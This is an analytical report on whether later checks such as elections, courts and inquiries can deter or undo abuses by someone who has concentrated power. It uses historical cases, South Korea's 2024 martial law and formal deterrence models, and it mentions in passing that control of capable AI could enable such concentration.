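# Can Later Review Bodies Restrain an Actor Who Has Concentrated Control?

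## What a later check is, and how it differs from a simultaneous one

Political systems restrain powerful people partly through checks that can stop a decision, such as a presidential veto, and partly through checks that come afterwards, such as a general election or an inquiry into a former minister's conduct. Later checks matter most once the first kind has failed, when somebody has gathered so much control that nobody around him can refuse him anything. The remaining hope is that a later parliament, court or electorate will put things right, or that the prospect of this will restrain him in the meantime. Constitutional history offers a long record for testing that hope. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, since a company or government office that controls very capable AI systems could come to make large decisions that outsiders cannot block at the time.

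In this report, a controller is a person, group or organisation that has gathered control over decisions others cannot easily block. A simultaneous check is a body whose consent or refusal takes effect while the controller is deciding or acting. A later check is a body that judges, reverses, renews or punishes after the controller has acted. A later check whose members took office only after the act, such as the next parliament, is also a successor body. The usual vocabulary does not separate checks by timing. Waldron's *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013) defines the principle of checks and balances as a requirement that one public body ordinarily get the agreement of another, which can therefore veto it. Its examples include both the American president's veto, which comes before a bill is law, and judicial review of legislation, which may come decades later.

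### What a later body can do

Later review bodies can do four different things, and doing one does not accomplish the others. They can judge an act by establishing what happened and declaring whether it was lawful, which is usually as far as a commission of inquiry goes. They can reverse an act, as when a new parliament repeals a statute, but this does not punish the person responsible. They can punish that person, but the act may still stand. Imprisoning a dictator, for example, does not return a confiscated farm. Finally, they can refuse to renew an office or power that is time-limited. This requires the least of the reviewers, because the office or power lapses if they do nothing.

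Scholars of public accountability divide these functions slightly differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) adopts their definition, under which an agent is accountable to a forum when the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. This definition emphasizes the power to obtain information, which the four functions take for granted, but does not list reversal separately. Such a forum could question and fine a controller over every decision he made without ever undoing one.

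### Why a later check has more ways to fail

When several bodies must all approve a decision, one refusal at the right moment blocks it. If three bodies each hold a veto and each independently refuses half of all bad decisions, one bad decision in eight gets through on average (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

A later check works only if four things all happen: the reviewer exists and has members when the time comes, it learns what the controller did, it decides against him, and somebody obeys the decision. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the steps before it succeeded, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. These figures are invented and illustrate only the direction of the effect. Extra conditions make a later check weaker, whereas extra veto holders make a simultaneous check stronger.

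The contrast is less clear in practice. A veto also works only if people obey it, and a controller with soldiers can ignore a vote as easily as a judgment. The comparison assumes that the checks are independent, and a controller will try to undermine that independence. He usually does this through appointments, and gaining influence over the body meant to review him is called capture. If he appoints all three veto holders, he faces something closer to one check than three. However, a veto can be used only when the decision is made, whereas reviewers can try again when a new witness appears or a different court takes the case. Three independent reviews, each with the 41 per cent chance above, would give about a 79 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A controller who has captured one of them has probably tried to capture the other two, so the true figure would be lower.

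### Madison's case, and the case for looking back

James Madison made the classic argument for simultaneous checks in the essays he wrote in 1788 to defend the draft American constitution. In Federalist 47 he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands were one man's or many, hereditary or elected. Waldron quotes this sentence, as does Sunstein in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*. In Federalist 51 Madison argued that written boundaries would not keep the departments of government apart, so each must have the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members must have a personal motive to use them. This design does not require virtuous officials, because even a senator who cares only for his own standing will resent a president who takes over the Senate's work.

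In Sunstein's modern example, Congress can make something a crime, but the executive must separately decide to prosecute, so a citizen faces punishment only when both layers of government agree. He adds that the argument fails if the second layer is lazy, corrupt or controlled by private groups, because its power to refuse then blocks decisions that should go ahead.

In Federalist 51, Madison calls dependence on the people the primary control on a government and describes internal checks as auxiliary precautions. That dependence comes through elections, in which voters judge what the government has already done. So even Madison, known as the theorist of the veto, relied primarily on a later check and added vetoes because experience had shown that elections were not enough.

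There are good reasons to want later checks as well as simultaneous ones. Some emergencies require action before anyone can consent, and a country may prefer to let its president act first and answer for it afterwards. A veto holder has to judge a decision by its predicted effects, while a later reviewer can see what happened. Reviewers also get information that was unavailable at the time, from documents and from subordinates who kept quiet while the controller could still dismiss them. But the longer reviewers wait to learn more, the less they can undo. Later review may also restrain officials beforehand, if they believe it will happen and will go against them.

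### Review after office in Athens and the Spanish empire

Some states scheduled reviews of their officials in advance. In classical Athens, every public officer underwent an examination, the euthyna, at the end of his term. He first submitted a statement of the public money he had handled to a board of ten accountants, the logistai. A second board of ten, the euthynoi, whom the city's council appointed, then heard any other objections to his conduct. They could dismiss an accusation or pass it on to the courts.

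The design of the euthyna met two of the four conditions. There were always reviewers, because the examination took place whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing, and they could find out what the officer had done, because he had to produce accounts and his enemies could come forward. Historians generally regard the euthyna as a serious working routine. It is much harder to say how often it caught a guilty man, since the well-documented cases survive mainly in courtroom speeches by political rivals. In the most famous case, Demosthenes prosecuted his rival Aeschines at the review of an embassy to Philip of Macedon. The case reached a jury in 343 BC, three years after the embassy, and Aeschines narrowly won.

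Castilian law had a counterpart, the juicio de residencia, which the Spanish crown applied to officials across its American empire, from viceroys to local magistrates and constables. At the end of an official's term, a judge reviewed his performance and heard anyone with a grievance. The procedure was largely automatic and implied no suspicion. The official could not leave the place he had governed or take another post until the review ended, which could take six months for a viceroy. Penalties were generally fines.

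The judge was usually the outgoing official's named successor. A successor is there in person and has the authority to make people answer, but he also has reasons to be too harsh or too lenient. His predecessor's disgrace makes his own start look better. However, he will face the same inquiry in a few years, and until then he needs the cooperation of the same local notables.

Historians disagree about the results. Some stress bribed judges and fines that higher authorities later reduced, while others point to the large amount of testimony the inquiries collected and the officials whose careers they ended. Besides the residencia, the crown used visitadores, inspectors the king could appoint at will to investigate a particular administration. The crown's hold on the most powerful officials seems to have loosened over time. A viceroy originally had to pass his residencia before his successor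 could take office, but by the eighteenth century the inquiry took place after he had returned to Spain.

Both institutions reviewed men who were leaving office. The Athenian's term was over, the viceroy served a king who could recall him, and nobody held a residencia of the king. Clause 61 of Magna Carta (1215), which Kun uses as his early example of accountability, tried to hold a reigning king to account. It let the barons elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring an offence before the king and demand redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter with all their might. The clause provided a forum, a way of questioning the king and a sanction, but within about ten weeks King John had obtained an annulment from the pope. Civil war followed, and the later reissues of the charter left the clause out.

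### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

South Korea recently saw both simultaneous and later checks applied to a single event. On the night of 3 December 2024, its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared emergency martial law. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, the 300-seat parliament, and had brought 22 impeachment motions against his officials. His decree banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties, and he sent soldiers and police to the parliament building.

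The cabinet, which has to deliberate before a president declares martial law, was the first simultaneous check on Yoon, but it did not stop him. According to the Constitutional Court's later verdict (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), Yoon briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers, gave them no opportunity to express an opinion and went ahead without their countersignatures. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that a majority of the Supreme Court has since concluded that the meeting could not have constrained him.

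The second was the Assembly. A South Korean president must lift martial law when a parliamentary majority demands it, according to DW's report of the night. Police sealed off the grounds, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Yoon ordered the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before a quorum could form. Soldiers were smashing windows as 190 lawmakers gathered. All 190 voted to end martial law, 157 minutes after Yoon declared it, according to *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). Yoon lifted it at about half past four in the morning.

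The vote was a simultaneous check, even though it came after the declaration, because troops were still acting on the decree and the vote stopped them. It could easily have been delayed. The defence minister had told the military's counterintelligence command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and party leaders. A vote held a week later, with those people in cells, would have been a later check.

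The refusal also depended on more than legal force. The Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could act only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. In 1952, a South Korean president faced with a similar resolution ignored it, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

The later checks have taken a good deal longer.

| Date | Body | Decision | Time since the declaration |
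|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024 | National Assembly | Votes 190 to 0 to lift martial law | 157 minutes |
| 14 December 2024 | National Assembly | Impeaches Yoon, which suspends his powers | 11 days |
| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removes him from office, 8 to 0 | 4 months |
| 19 February 2026 | District court | Sentences him to life in prison for leading an insurrection | 14 months |
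| 9 July 2026 | Supreme Court | Upholds seven years for obstructing his arrest and related offences | 19 months |
| 4 December 2026 | Seoul High Court | Cuts his sentence over drone flights into North Korea from 30 years to 23 | 24 months |
| 26 January 2027 | Appeal court | Verdict due in the insurrection case | nearly 26 months |

Yoon's removal shows how narrowly the first condition, that a reviewer exists, can be met. An earlier impeachment motion had never come to a vote, and the second needed two-thirds of the Assembly. The case then went to a Constitutional Court with only eight of its nine seats filled. Hong points out in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that removal takes six votes and that two of the eight judges were due to retire on 18 April, two weeks after the court ruled. Even if the court could still have heard the case with six judges, a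 single dissent would have kept Yoon in office.

Yoon also argued that martial law had been too brief to do harm, so there was nothing left to decide. The judges answered that the grounds for impeachment arose with the declaration itself, so they could still judge the act even though parliament had already reversed it.

Yoon fought hardest over knowledge and obedience. His seven-year sentence, now final, covers his use of the presidential security service to obstruct investigators who came to detain him in January 2025. It also covers his falsifying the martial law proclamation to hide the missing cabinet deliberation and later destroying the document, as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* describes. The drone case shows the clearest benefit of reviewing late. The Seoul High Court found that Yoon's side had sent drones into North Korea to provoke it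 and create a pretext for martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports. The lawmakers who voted that night could rule on the decree but could do nothing about its preparation.

The Yoon case is weaker evidence for later checks than it looks, because Yoon had lost control within six hours and could no longer dismiss or arrest the judges who tried him. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, notes that Korean courts had also found earlier emergency decrees unconstitutional, but only after the country became a democracy, and that until then the public could do little but endure. The 2025 ruling came faster and removed a president with two years left in his term, but the Assembly's vote had made it possible.

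The criminal trials go on. By the second anniversary of the martial law declaration, prosecutors had indicted 75 people in 43 cases and trial courts had acquitted 15 of the 56 who faced insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that eight of the ten criminal cases against Yoon were still unresolved. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court held that the declaration was beyond doubt unconstitutional. It also narrowed the crime of insurrection, which now requires that a defendant was willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order, not just aware that it might happen. The court then voted nine to three to send the case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, back for a new hearing.

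Leaders of the Democratic Party, which opposed Yoon in 2024 and now governs, called this a "judicial insurrection" and threatened to impeach the chief justice. By 3 December, Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *Two years after martial law* was treating the impeachment as a plan under way and reporting that judges had spoken out against it. The judges due to rule in January on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence will know about this dispute.

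## How the prospect of later review restrains a controller beforehand

South Korea's courts began trying Yoon only after his attempt had failed. Later review would do more good if the prospect of it deterred a controller from making the attempt at all. Deterrence matters most for acts that nobody can undo, because a later body can help with those only by discouraging them beforehand.

### When a controller has reason to abstain

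Suppose a controller is considering an unlawful act, such as cancelling an election, that would be worth G to him. If punishment were certain and immediate and he would lose L from it, he would abstain whenever G was smaller than L.

Later punishment is uncertain because any of the four steps in the chain described earlier can fail, which reduces the controller's expected loss. Let s be the chance that an independent reviewer exists later, d that the reviewer discovers the act, a that the reviewer decides against him, and e that somebody enforces the decision. His expected loss is then s·d·a·e·L.

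Delay shrinks the loss further, because people care less about a distant loss than a near one. Economists represent this with a yearly discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a loss one year away weighs 90 per cent as much as the same loss today, and a loss T years away weighs δ^T as much. So the controller abstains when

G < s · d · a · e · δ^T · L

With all four chances at 0.8, δ at 0.9 and a delay of four years, L is multiplied by about 0.27, so the penalty has to be about 3.7 times the gain to deter the act. Courts can often impose a penalty that large. For example, an official who takes a bribe may lose a career worth several times the bribe.

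But the act itself can remove the reviewers, as when the controller cancels the election that would have replaced him or packs the court that would have tried him. If s falls to 0.1, the penalty has to be about 30 times the gain to deter him.

| Case (δ = 0.9) | Delay | Product in front of L | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four chances 0.8 | 4 years | 0.27 | 3.7 × G |
| All four chances 0.8 | 20 years | 0.050 | 20 × G |
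| Act cuts s to 0.1, other chances 0.8 | 4 years | 0.034 | 30 × G |
| Act cuts s to 0.1, other chances 1 | 4 years | 0.066 | 15 × G |
| Act cuts s to 0.1, other chances 0.8 | 20 years | 0.006 | 160 × G |

These inputs are invented, like those in the previous section. In the fourth row, perfect evidence, fearless judges and obedient police only halve the penalty needed to deter the controller, because they don't help unless the reviewer is independent.

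Later checks are especially weak against a very powerful actor because he can change s by his own act, and the acts that most need deterring are often the ones that change it. A mayor who steals cannot abolish the courts, so his theft leaves s the same. Suppose the worst a court could do to a controller is equivalent to a loss of 100. In the first row of the table, the prospect of review deters him from any act that would gain him less than 27. If the act removes the reviewers, that prospect deters him only when he would gain less than about 3.4. Fear of the court might therefore keep him from raiding the treasury but not from abolishing the court. In some cases, fear of trial makes a leader cling to office.

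The condition is a simplification. It uses the chances the controller believes in, and a ruler whose advisers bring him only good news may greatly underestimate s or a. It assumes that he decides by calculation alone, without conscience, pride or a taste for gambling, and it covers only one act at a time.

A later body that reverses an act without punishing anyone takes away only the gains the controller has not yet enjoyed. That may restrain a controller who wants his policy to outlive him, but it would do little to restrain one who wanted the money. The prospect of reversal can even encourage bad decisions. Law & Liberty's *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo* compares judicial review to car insurance. Insured drivers drive more and take less care, and legislators who expect judges to strike down their mistakes may pass more laws with less thought.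 The essay presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

### Losing office as the penalty

*Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) traces the formal study of this kind of restraint to two papers on elections, one by Robert Barro and one by John Ferejohn. In both, voters can punish a politician only by refusing to re-elect him.

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) models an officeholder who can overpay government contractors and get part of the money back, for instance as campaign contributions or business for his law firm. The officeholder therefore wants a bigger budget than the public does. The voters all want the same budget and can see what he spends. They set a spending limit and re-elect him only if he stays within it.

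Let P be the most private income he could take per year in office, p the amount he can take within the voters' limit, W his salary and w what he would earn outside politics. Suppose he wants one more term. If he takes everything now, he gets P this term and has to live on w in the next. If he stays within the limit, he gets only p this term, but in the next, which is his last, he can take P on top of his salary. With T as the length of a term, he accepts the limit when

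P − p < δ^T · (P + W − w)

This is the deterrence condition with all four chances set to 1. The left side is what he gains by misbehaving now, and the right side is the discounted value of the office he would lose. The voters set the lowest limit he is willing to stay within. If P is 100, his salary equals his outside pay and δ is 0.9, that limit is 19 with two-year terms, about 34 with four-year terms and 57 with eight-year terms.

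So review only partly restrains the officeholder, even when every step of it is certain to work. A higher salary restrains him more, because he has more to lose. If the salary is low enough, office is worth no more to him than private life, and the voters cannot restrain him. The result is the same however many terms he hopes to serve, except that he takes the full 100 in the last one. Barro suggests that a pension conditional on good conduct, or a party that hands out later appointments, might restrain him in that last term.

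Barro also assumes that the incumbent has no control over when elections take place or who may stand in them, which fixes s at 1. This assumption is reasonable for most elected politicians but false for actors who have concentrated control.

Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) changes two things. First, the contest for office goes on indefinitely, as it does between parties that outlive their leaders. Ferejohn points out that if there were a known last term, voters would refuse to elect anyone to it, so the term before would become the last, and so on back to the start. Second, the officeholder learns how favourable circumstances are and chooses how hard to work, but voters observe only the product of the two, so they cannot tell whether a poor result came from low effort or bad luck.

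Voters' best available rule is to set a standard, keeping the officeholder if results reach it and dismissing him if they do not. In Ferejohn's simplest case, circumstances are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the burden of effort on the officeholder rises in proportion to the effort he makes. The best standard then makes him work only when circumstances fall in the better half of the range. Otherwise he does nothing and accepts defeat. Ferejohn considers only pass-or-fail rules. According to *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, the general question of how voters should best use the vote when they can see only results remained unresolved for nearly four decades after his paper.

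In Ferejohn's model, as in Barro's, voters have more control when office is worth more. They have less when a defeated party can expect to return soon. In a strict two-party system, the loser returns to office as soon as the winner performs badly, so a defeated party loses less and L is smaller.

His most worrying result concerns voters who want different things. Suppose three voters each demand 10 from the government in return for their vote. The incumbent needs only two of them and leaves the third with nothing. The third lowers his demand to 9 to get into the majority, one of the others undercuts him, and this continues until all three demand nothing and the incumbent does nothing for any of them. A controller facing such voters could escape restraint without canceling the election. Voters can avoid this by judging the incumbent on a shared measure, such as the growth of the whole economy,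 but they would have to agree on the measure, and politicians would keep tempting groups of them to abandon it.

### What separate bodies add to elections

Elections leave the officeholder some room for abuse in both models. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) ask whether dividing the government reduces that room for abuse. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which settles who makes decisions but cannot settle in advance what those decisions will be. In their analysis, elections are the main discipline on the people who make the decisions, but they are not enough.

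They argue that separating the executive from the legislature helps voters only if the two bodies' interests conflict and policy requires both to agree. Each body then has a reason to block what the other tries to take for itself.

Separating powers without these conditions can make things worse. *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, the earlier version of Persson, Roland and Tabellini's paper, warns of a common-pool problem, in which several people draw on one fund and none has a reason to spare it. A single ruler who expects to be in office next year has some reason to leave money in the treasury. But if two bodies can each spend without the other's consent, either may take what the other leaves. The rules for appointing them also have to prevent collusion, since two bodies that share the proceeds are no better for voters than one.

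The requirement that both bodies agree is a simultaneous check. On this account, elections, which are a later check, work better when a simultaneous check is already in place. A controller who removes the legislature's veto would therefore weaken elections too, even if he leaves them unchanged.

### Why a ruler would hold an election he might lose

All of these models assume that the election will happen and that the loser will leave. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) asks why a ruler would hold an election or step down after losing one. No outside authority can make him, so only the threat of revolt remains. But if that threat is strong enough to make a ruler hold elections, citizens could presumably use it directly to make him govern well, and elections would be unnecessary.

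Fearon's 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* solves the puzzle with models that change what citizens can see. In each period, a ruler receives a sum v, divides some of it among the citizens and keeps the rest. Each protester loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls from power if enough citizens protest.

Suppose first that everybody sees what everybody received. Citizens can then sustain an agreement that gives them up to δv between them. If v is 100 and δ is 0.9, they get 90 and the ruler keeps 10. They cannot get more, because the ruler can always seize the whole 100 once and lose power, and keeping 10 in every period forever is worth exactly 100 to him. The agreement requires every citizen to join a revolt if the ruler cheats even one of them, and each joins because they expect the agreement to collapse for good otherwise. A worse outcome is also always possible, in which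 nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to, and the ruler keeps everything.

Now suppose that each citizen sees only his own share and that the public does not notice very small protests. A citizen the ruler has cheated does not know whether others were cheated too, and his protest alone achieves nothing. Fearon proves that the citizens then get nothing in any peaceful equilibrium, meaning any stable pattern of behaviour without revolts.

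Elections restore the 90. If the ruler cancels a scheduled vote, everybody sees it at the same moment and knows that everybody else has seen it, so they can revolt together. If the vote goes ahead, the count adds up grievances that people held separately. A ruler who loses can leave peacefully or stay and face the same united revolt.

On this account, the next election will take place because people would rise up if it did not, and s comes from that threat. The account also shows how a controller could lower s, and Fearon discusses two ways.

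A faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election, and the winners cannot credibly promise to pay it enough to accept defeat. Fearon's draft illustrates this with a version of an earlier argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Suppose the faction would win a civil conflict nine times in ten and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth. It does better by accepting elections only if it expects to win at least 72 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.8). Fearon does not think this explains why countries hold elections, since tossing a weighted coin would share out power just as well, but it does show how much a ruler with an army can demand. He finds that a party system in which today's losers may win later can keep the army's faction within the rules. However, it also weakens control over whoever governs, because defeat hurts less.

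The other is quiet fraud. A few altered counts or a friendlier electoral commission gives citizens no common signal to act on, unlike a public event such as a cancelled election or Yoon's declaration of martial law. Fearon shows that where independent organisations can observe and announce how discontented people are, an incumbent may prefer to commit to fair elections rather than face an occasional costly revolt.

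Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, apply the idea to foreign election observers. In a new democracy the opposition is likely to allege fraud even if there was none, so the ruler gains little from an honest count. Reputable observers help people protest together against a stolen election, and they discredit losers who falsely allege fraud after a fair one. The pattern of protests after elections fits their argument. It follows that a controller who captures his reviewers gradually is harder to deter than one who sends in soldiers.

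### When the loss has a ceiling

A state faces a similar choice in accident law. It can regulate a dangerous activity in advance, or let people do as they like and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine which is better.

Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its risks better than an official would, because it leaves the decision to them. It is also often cheaper to administer, because nothing has to happen until someone is harmed. Regulation works better when those responsible might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for all the harm. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*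 (Shavell 1984), he argues that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability alone is too weak.

Two of the four factors favor acting against a controller beforehand, because he may well escape trial and no court could take enough from him to match the harm. The argument for acting afterwards is that he knows more about his own plans than any outsider does.

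*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies people who are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. A chemical plant might have a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do 100 million dollars of damage, and a safety system costing 2 million might halve that chance. The system would prevent 5 million of expected damage, so the owner ought to install it. But if he has only 20 million to lose, it saves him just 1 million in expected payments, so he leaves it out. If the possible damage were a billion dollars, the system would prevent 50 million of expected damage but still save him only 1 million.

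The deterrence condition also leaves out the harm to other people. Lawmakers can account for that harm by making the penalty L larger for worse acts, but L cannot exceed everything a court can take from one person, while the harm can grow without limit. A ruler who already faces life imprisonment for one massacre therefore risks little more by ordering another.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the problem of defendants who escape being caught from the problem of defendants who cannot pay, which earlier writers had treated as one. A state can make up for a low chance of punishment by punishing more heavily, but only up to what the defendant has to lose. A controller who can remove his reviewers presents both problems at once. If he stands to gain 10 and the penalty needs to be 30 times that to deter him, the court would have to take 300 from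 a man who has only 100 to lose.

A fair objection is that a ruler's gain may also be limited, since someone who already has office, wealth and safety can get only so much pleasure from more of them and has a great deal to lose. This probably does restrain many comfortable rulers. It is less likely to restrain rulers who believe in a cause, because they may value its success above their own lives. People who seek unlimited power also presumably want it more than most people do.

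The failures that remain are more serious when the act is irreversible. Suppose the prospect of review works so well that a controller commits some grave act only once in fifty years on average, a 2 per cent chance each year. A country can tolerate that rate if successors can repair the damage. But if the damage is permanent, the country has to avoid the act every year, and the chance of at least one occurrence in fifty years is about 64 per cent.

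### Deterring the people who carry out the orders

Most controllers need other people to act for them, and those people are easier to deter because they gain much less from the act and have nearly as much to lose.

Suppose an army officer receives an order to arrest members of parliament. Obeying would bring him a promotion worth 2, and a prison sentence would be a loss of 100. Even if the act cuts s to 0.1, his expected loss is about 3.4, so he has reason to refuse. The man who gave the order might gain 50 from it, and the same prospect of prison would not deter him.

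But the controller can punish refusal immediately. If disobedience would cost the officer his job, which is worth 5 to him, he gives up 7 by refusing, while his expected loss from obeying is only 3.4, so he obeys. His choice also depends on what he thinks the other officers will do. If he expects most of them to refuse, the attempt will probably fail, the courts will survive and the controller will be unable to dismiss him. With s back at 0.8, his expected loss from obeying is 27. Whether officers expect each other to obey or to refuse, the expectation can be self-fulfilling, as with Fearon's citizens. A clear public rule that certain orders are unlawful helps because each officer then knows that the others know it too.

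The passivity of the soldiers and police on the night of Yoon's martial law gives some support to the idea that the prospect of later review restrains a controller's subordinates. But nobody knows how many of the soldiers feared a court and how many simply did not want to drag lawmakers out of a building. The Supreme Court's narrower definition of insurrection may weaken the effect, because a subordinate who knows a plan's purpose but does not embrace it is now less likely to be convicted.

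The choice of penalty matters as well. In the standard theory of regulating firms, it makes no difference how the state divides a fine between an employer and an employee. Pommey (2026) shows that this does not hold when the people responsible cannot pay, and that in some cases the whole penalty should fall on the employer. If nobody can reach the controller, the state may have only his subordinates left to punish. Fining them would do little, because he can reimburse them. He cannot return years spent in prison, although he can promise a pardon, which is worth something only if he stays in power long enough to grant it. Barro's conditional pension may suit subordinates better than a head of government, since they are more likely to depend on it.

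A controller can weaken this restraint in several ways. He can choose people who already face long sentences for earlier crimes and so have little more to lose, or divide a task so that no one sees enough of it to recognise a crime. He can also reduce the number of people he needs, and highly capable AI might let him reduce it a great deal. If an act requires ten officers and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. With two officers, it is 64 per cent. Each officer who can refuse is a simultaneous check, even if he refuses because he fears a trial that may be years away.

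## When fear of later punishment gives a controller a reason to keep power

The deterrence condition describes a controller who has not yet done anything wrong. Once he has, the same penalty affects his decision about whether to give up power. In office he can usually keep prosecutors and judges away from himself, but he loses that protection when he leaves. A harsher penalty therefore discourages the first abuse, but it also gives a controller who commits one anyway more reason to stay in power.

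### Where a harsher penalty flips the choice

Suppose a ruler has committed a punishable abuse and his term is about to end. If he leaves, his expected penalty is qL, where L is the size of the penalty and q is a probability that combines the chances of review with the discount for delay.

Staying costs him c, which covers the bribes, rigged votes and arrests he needs to hold on. There is also a chance r that he falls anyway. The penalty then reaches him with a higher probability, q′, because people who have just overthrown a ruler seldom let him go home. If he survives, he enjoys V, the value of more time in office. He holds on when

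q·L > c + r·q′·L − (1 − r)·V

Suppose q is 0.5, q′ is 0.8, c is 20 and V is 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice flips.

| Penalty L | Loss if he leaves | Loss if he stays, with a 30% chance of falling | Loss if he stays, with a 70% chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 37 | 73 |
| 200 | 100 | 61 | 129 |

If the controller has a 30 per cent chance of falling, he leaves when the penalty is below 50 and stays when it is above 50. If he has a 70 per cent chance of falling, he always leaves, and a harsher penalty gives him more reason to do so. In general, a higher L gives him more reason to stay only if q is greater than r·q′, meaning that he is more likely to be punished if he leaves than if he tries to stay.

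A ruler who foresees this will also take it into account before his first abuse. With a penalty of 100, he would expect to lose 50 if he had to leave, but he can limit the loss to 37 by staying, so the penalty deters only abuses worth less than 37 to him. Suppose one abuse is worth 30 to him and another is worth 40. If the penalty is 40, he expects to lose 20, so he would commit either abuse and then leave on time. If the penalty is 100, he refrains from the smaller abuse but commits the larger one and then refuses to leave.

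### Caesar and the threat of a trial

The most famous supposed case is Julius Caesar, who led his army into Italy in January 49 BC and started a civil war. He had been consul, one of Rome's two annual heads of government, in 59 BC, and his opponents said that he had passed laws despite vetoes and religious prohibitions. He then governed Gaul for nearly ten years, and nobody could prosecute him while he held that command. A law of 52 BC allowed him to stand for a second consulship without coming to Rome, so he could have gone straight from one protected office to the next.

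On the traditional account, Julius Caesar went to war because his enemies were trying to force a gap between his offices, when he would have no immunity and they could put him on trial. The biographer Suetonius, writing about a century and a half later, reports that some people believed this, and that the senator Cato had long threatened to prosecute Caesar as soon as he gave up his army. Suetonius's best evidence comes from Asinius Pollio, a historian who served under Caesar. Pollio recorded that Caesar looked over the dead after the battle of Pharsalus and said that his enemies had wanted this, and that they would have convicted him if he had not turned to his army for help.

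Morstein-Marx (2007), in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution and His "Ratio Absentis"*, argues that the threat of trial was never serious enough to explain the war. In a letter from late December 50 BC, weeks before the war began, the politician Cicero works through every move open to each side. The only way he considers of keeping Caesar from the consulship is to refuse his candidacy, and he never mentions a trial. Caesar's own history of the war does not mention one either, although a plot to convict the conqueror of Gaul would have helped his case.

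A conviction would also have been hard to get, because Caesar was a popular hero and in the 50s BC the tribunes, magistrates who could veto official acts, had already protected him from one attempted prosecution. Morstein-Marx reads the remark at Pharsalus as a general excusing himself in front of thousands of dead citizens. On his account, Caesar was fighting for his *dignitas*, the standing his victories had earned him, which in practice meant a second consulship and a triumph, the formal victory parade. In 60 BC Cato had forced him to choose between a triumph and running for consul, and Caesar did not mean to let that happen again.

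The strongest evidence against the view that Caesar went to war to avoid prosecution comes from the offers he made and refused. During 50 BC his main rival, Pompey, proposed that Caesar give up his army and province and wait outside the city boundary for the election. Caesar refused, although he would have kept his formal command there, and with it his immunity. In late January 49 BC, two weeks into the war, he offered to give up his privilege of standing for consul in his absence and to campaign in Rome in person, which would have exposed him to prosecution. Cicero thought this deal would give Caesar the consulship, and did not mention a trial.

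The January offer is weaker evidence than the refusal, since Caesar made it with an army in Italy and may have felt safer than he had a month before. The argument from silence also has limits, even with sources this full. Historians had been moving back towards the traditional account when Morstein-Marx wrote, and he concedes that Caesar might eventually have been in danger if he had lost the consulship. But his argument casts enough doubt on that account that Caesar should not serve as the model case of a ruler who went to war because he feared prosecution. If Morstein-Marx is right, immunity would not have prevented the war, because Caesar turned down an arrangement that preserved it.

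### What happens to leaders after they lose office

Studying this question statistically requires a record of how leaders left office and what happened to them afterward. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza built one, Archigos, which covers leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and records each leader's fate one year after losing power.

*Which Way Out* (Goemans, 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. It separates regular exits, such as retirement or electoral defeat, from irregular ones, such as coups and revolts. About 8 per cent of leaders who left in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with about 80 per cent of those removed irregularly. Of the leaders removed irregularly, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent were killed.

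These figures correspond roughly to q and q′. If q is 0.08 and q′ is 0.8, a harsher penalty would push a ruler towards staying only if his chance of falling were below 10 per cent. For most leaders, then, leaving by the rules is the sensible way to avoid punishment. However, most of the leaders who did so had probably done little that anyone wanted to punish, and those with the most to fear may have avoided regular exits for that reason. The 8 per cent therefore understates the risk to a guilty ruler who retires, and the one-year limit leaves out slow prosecutions.

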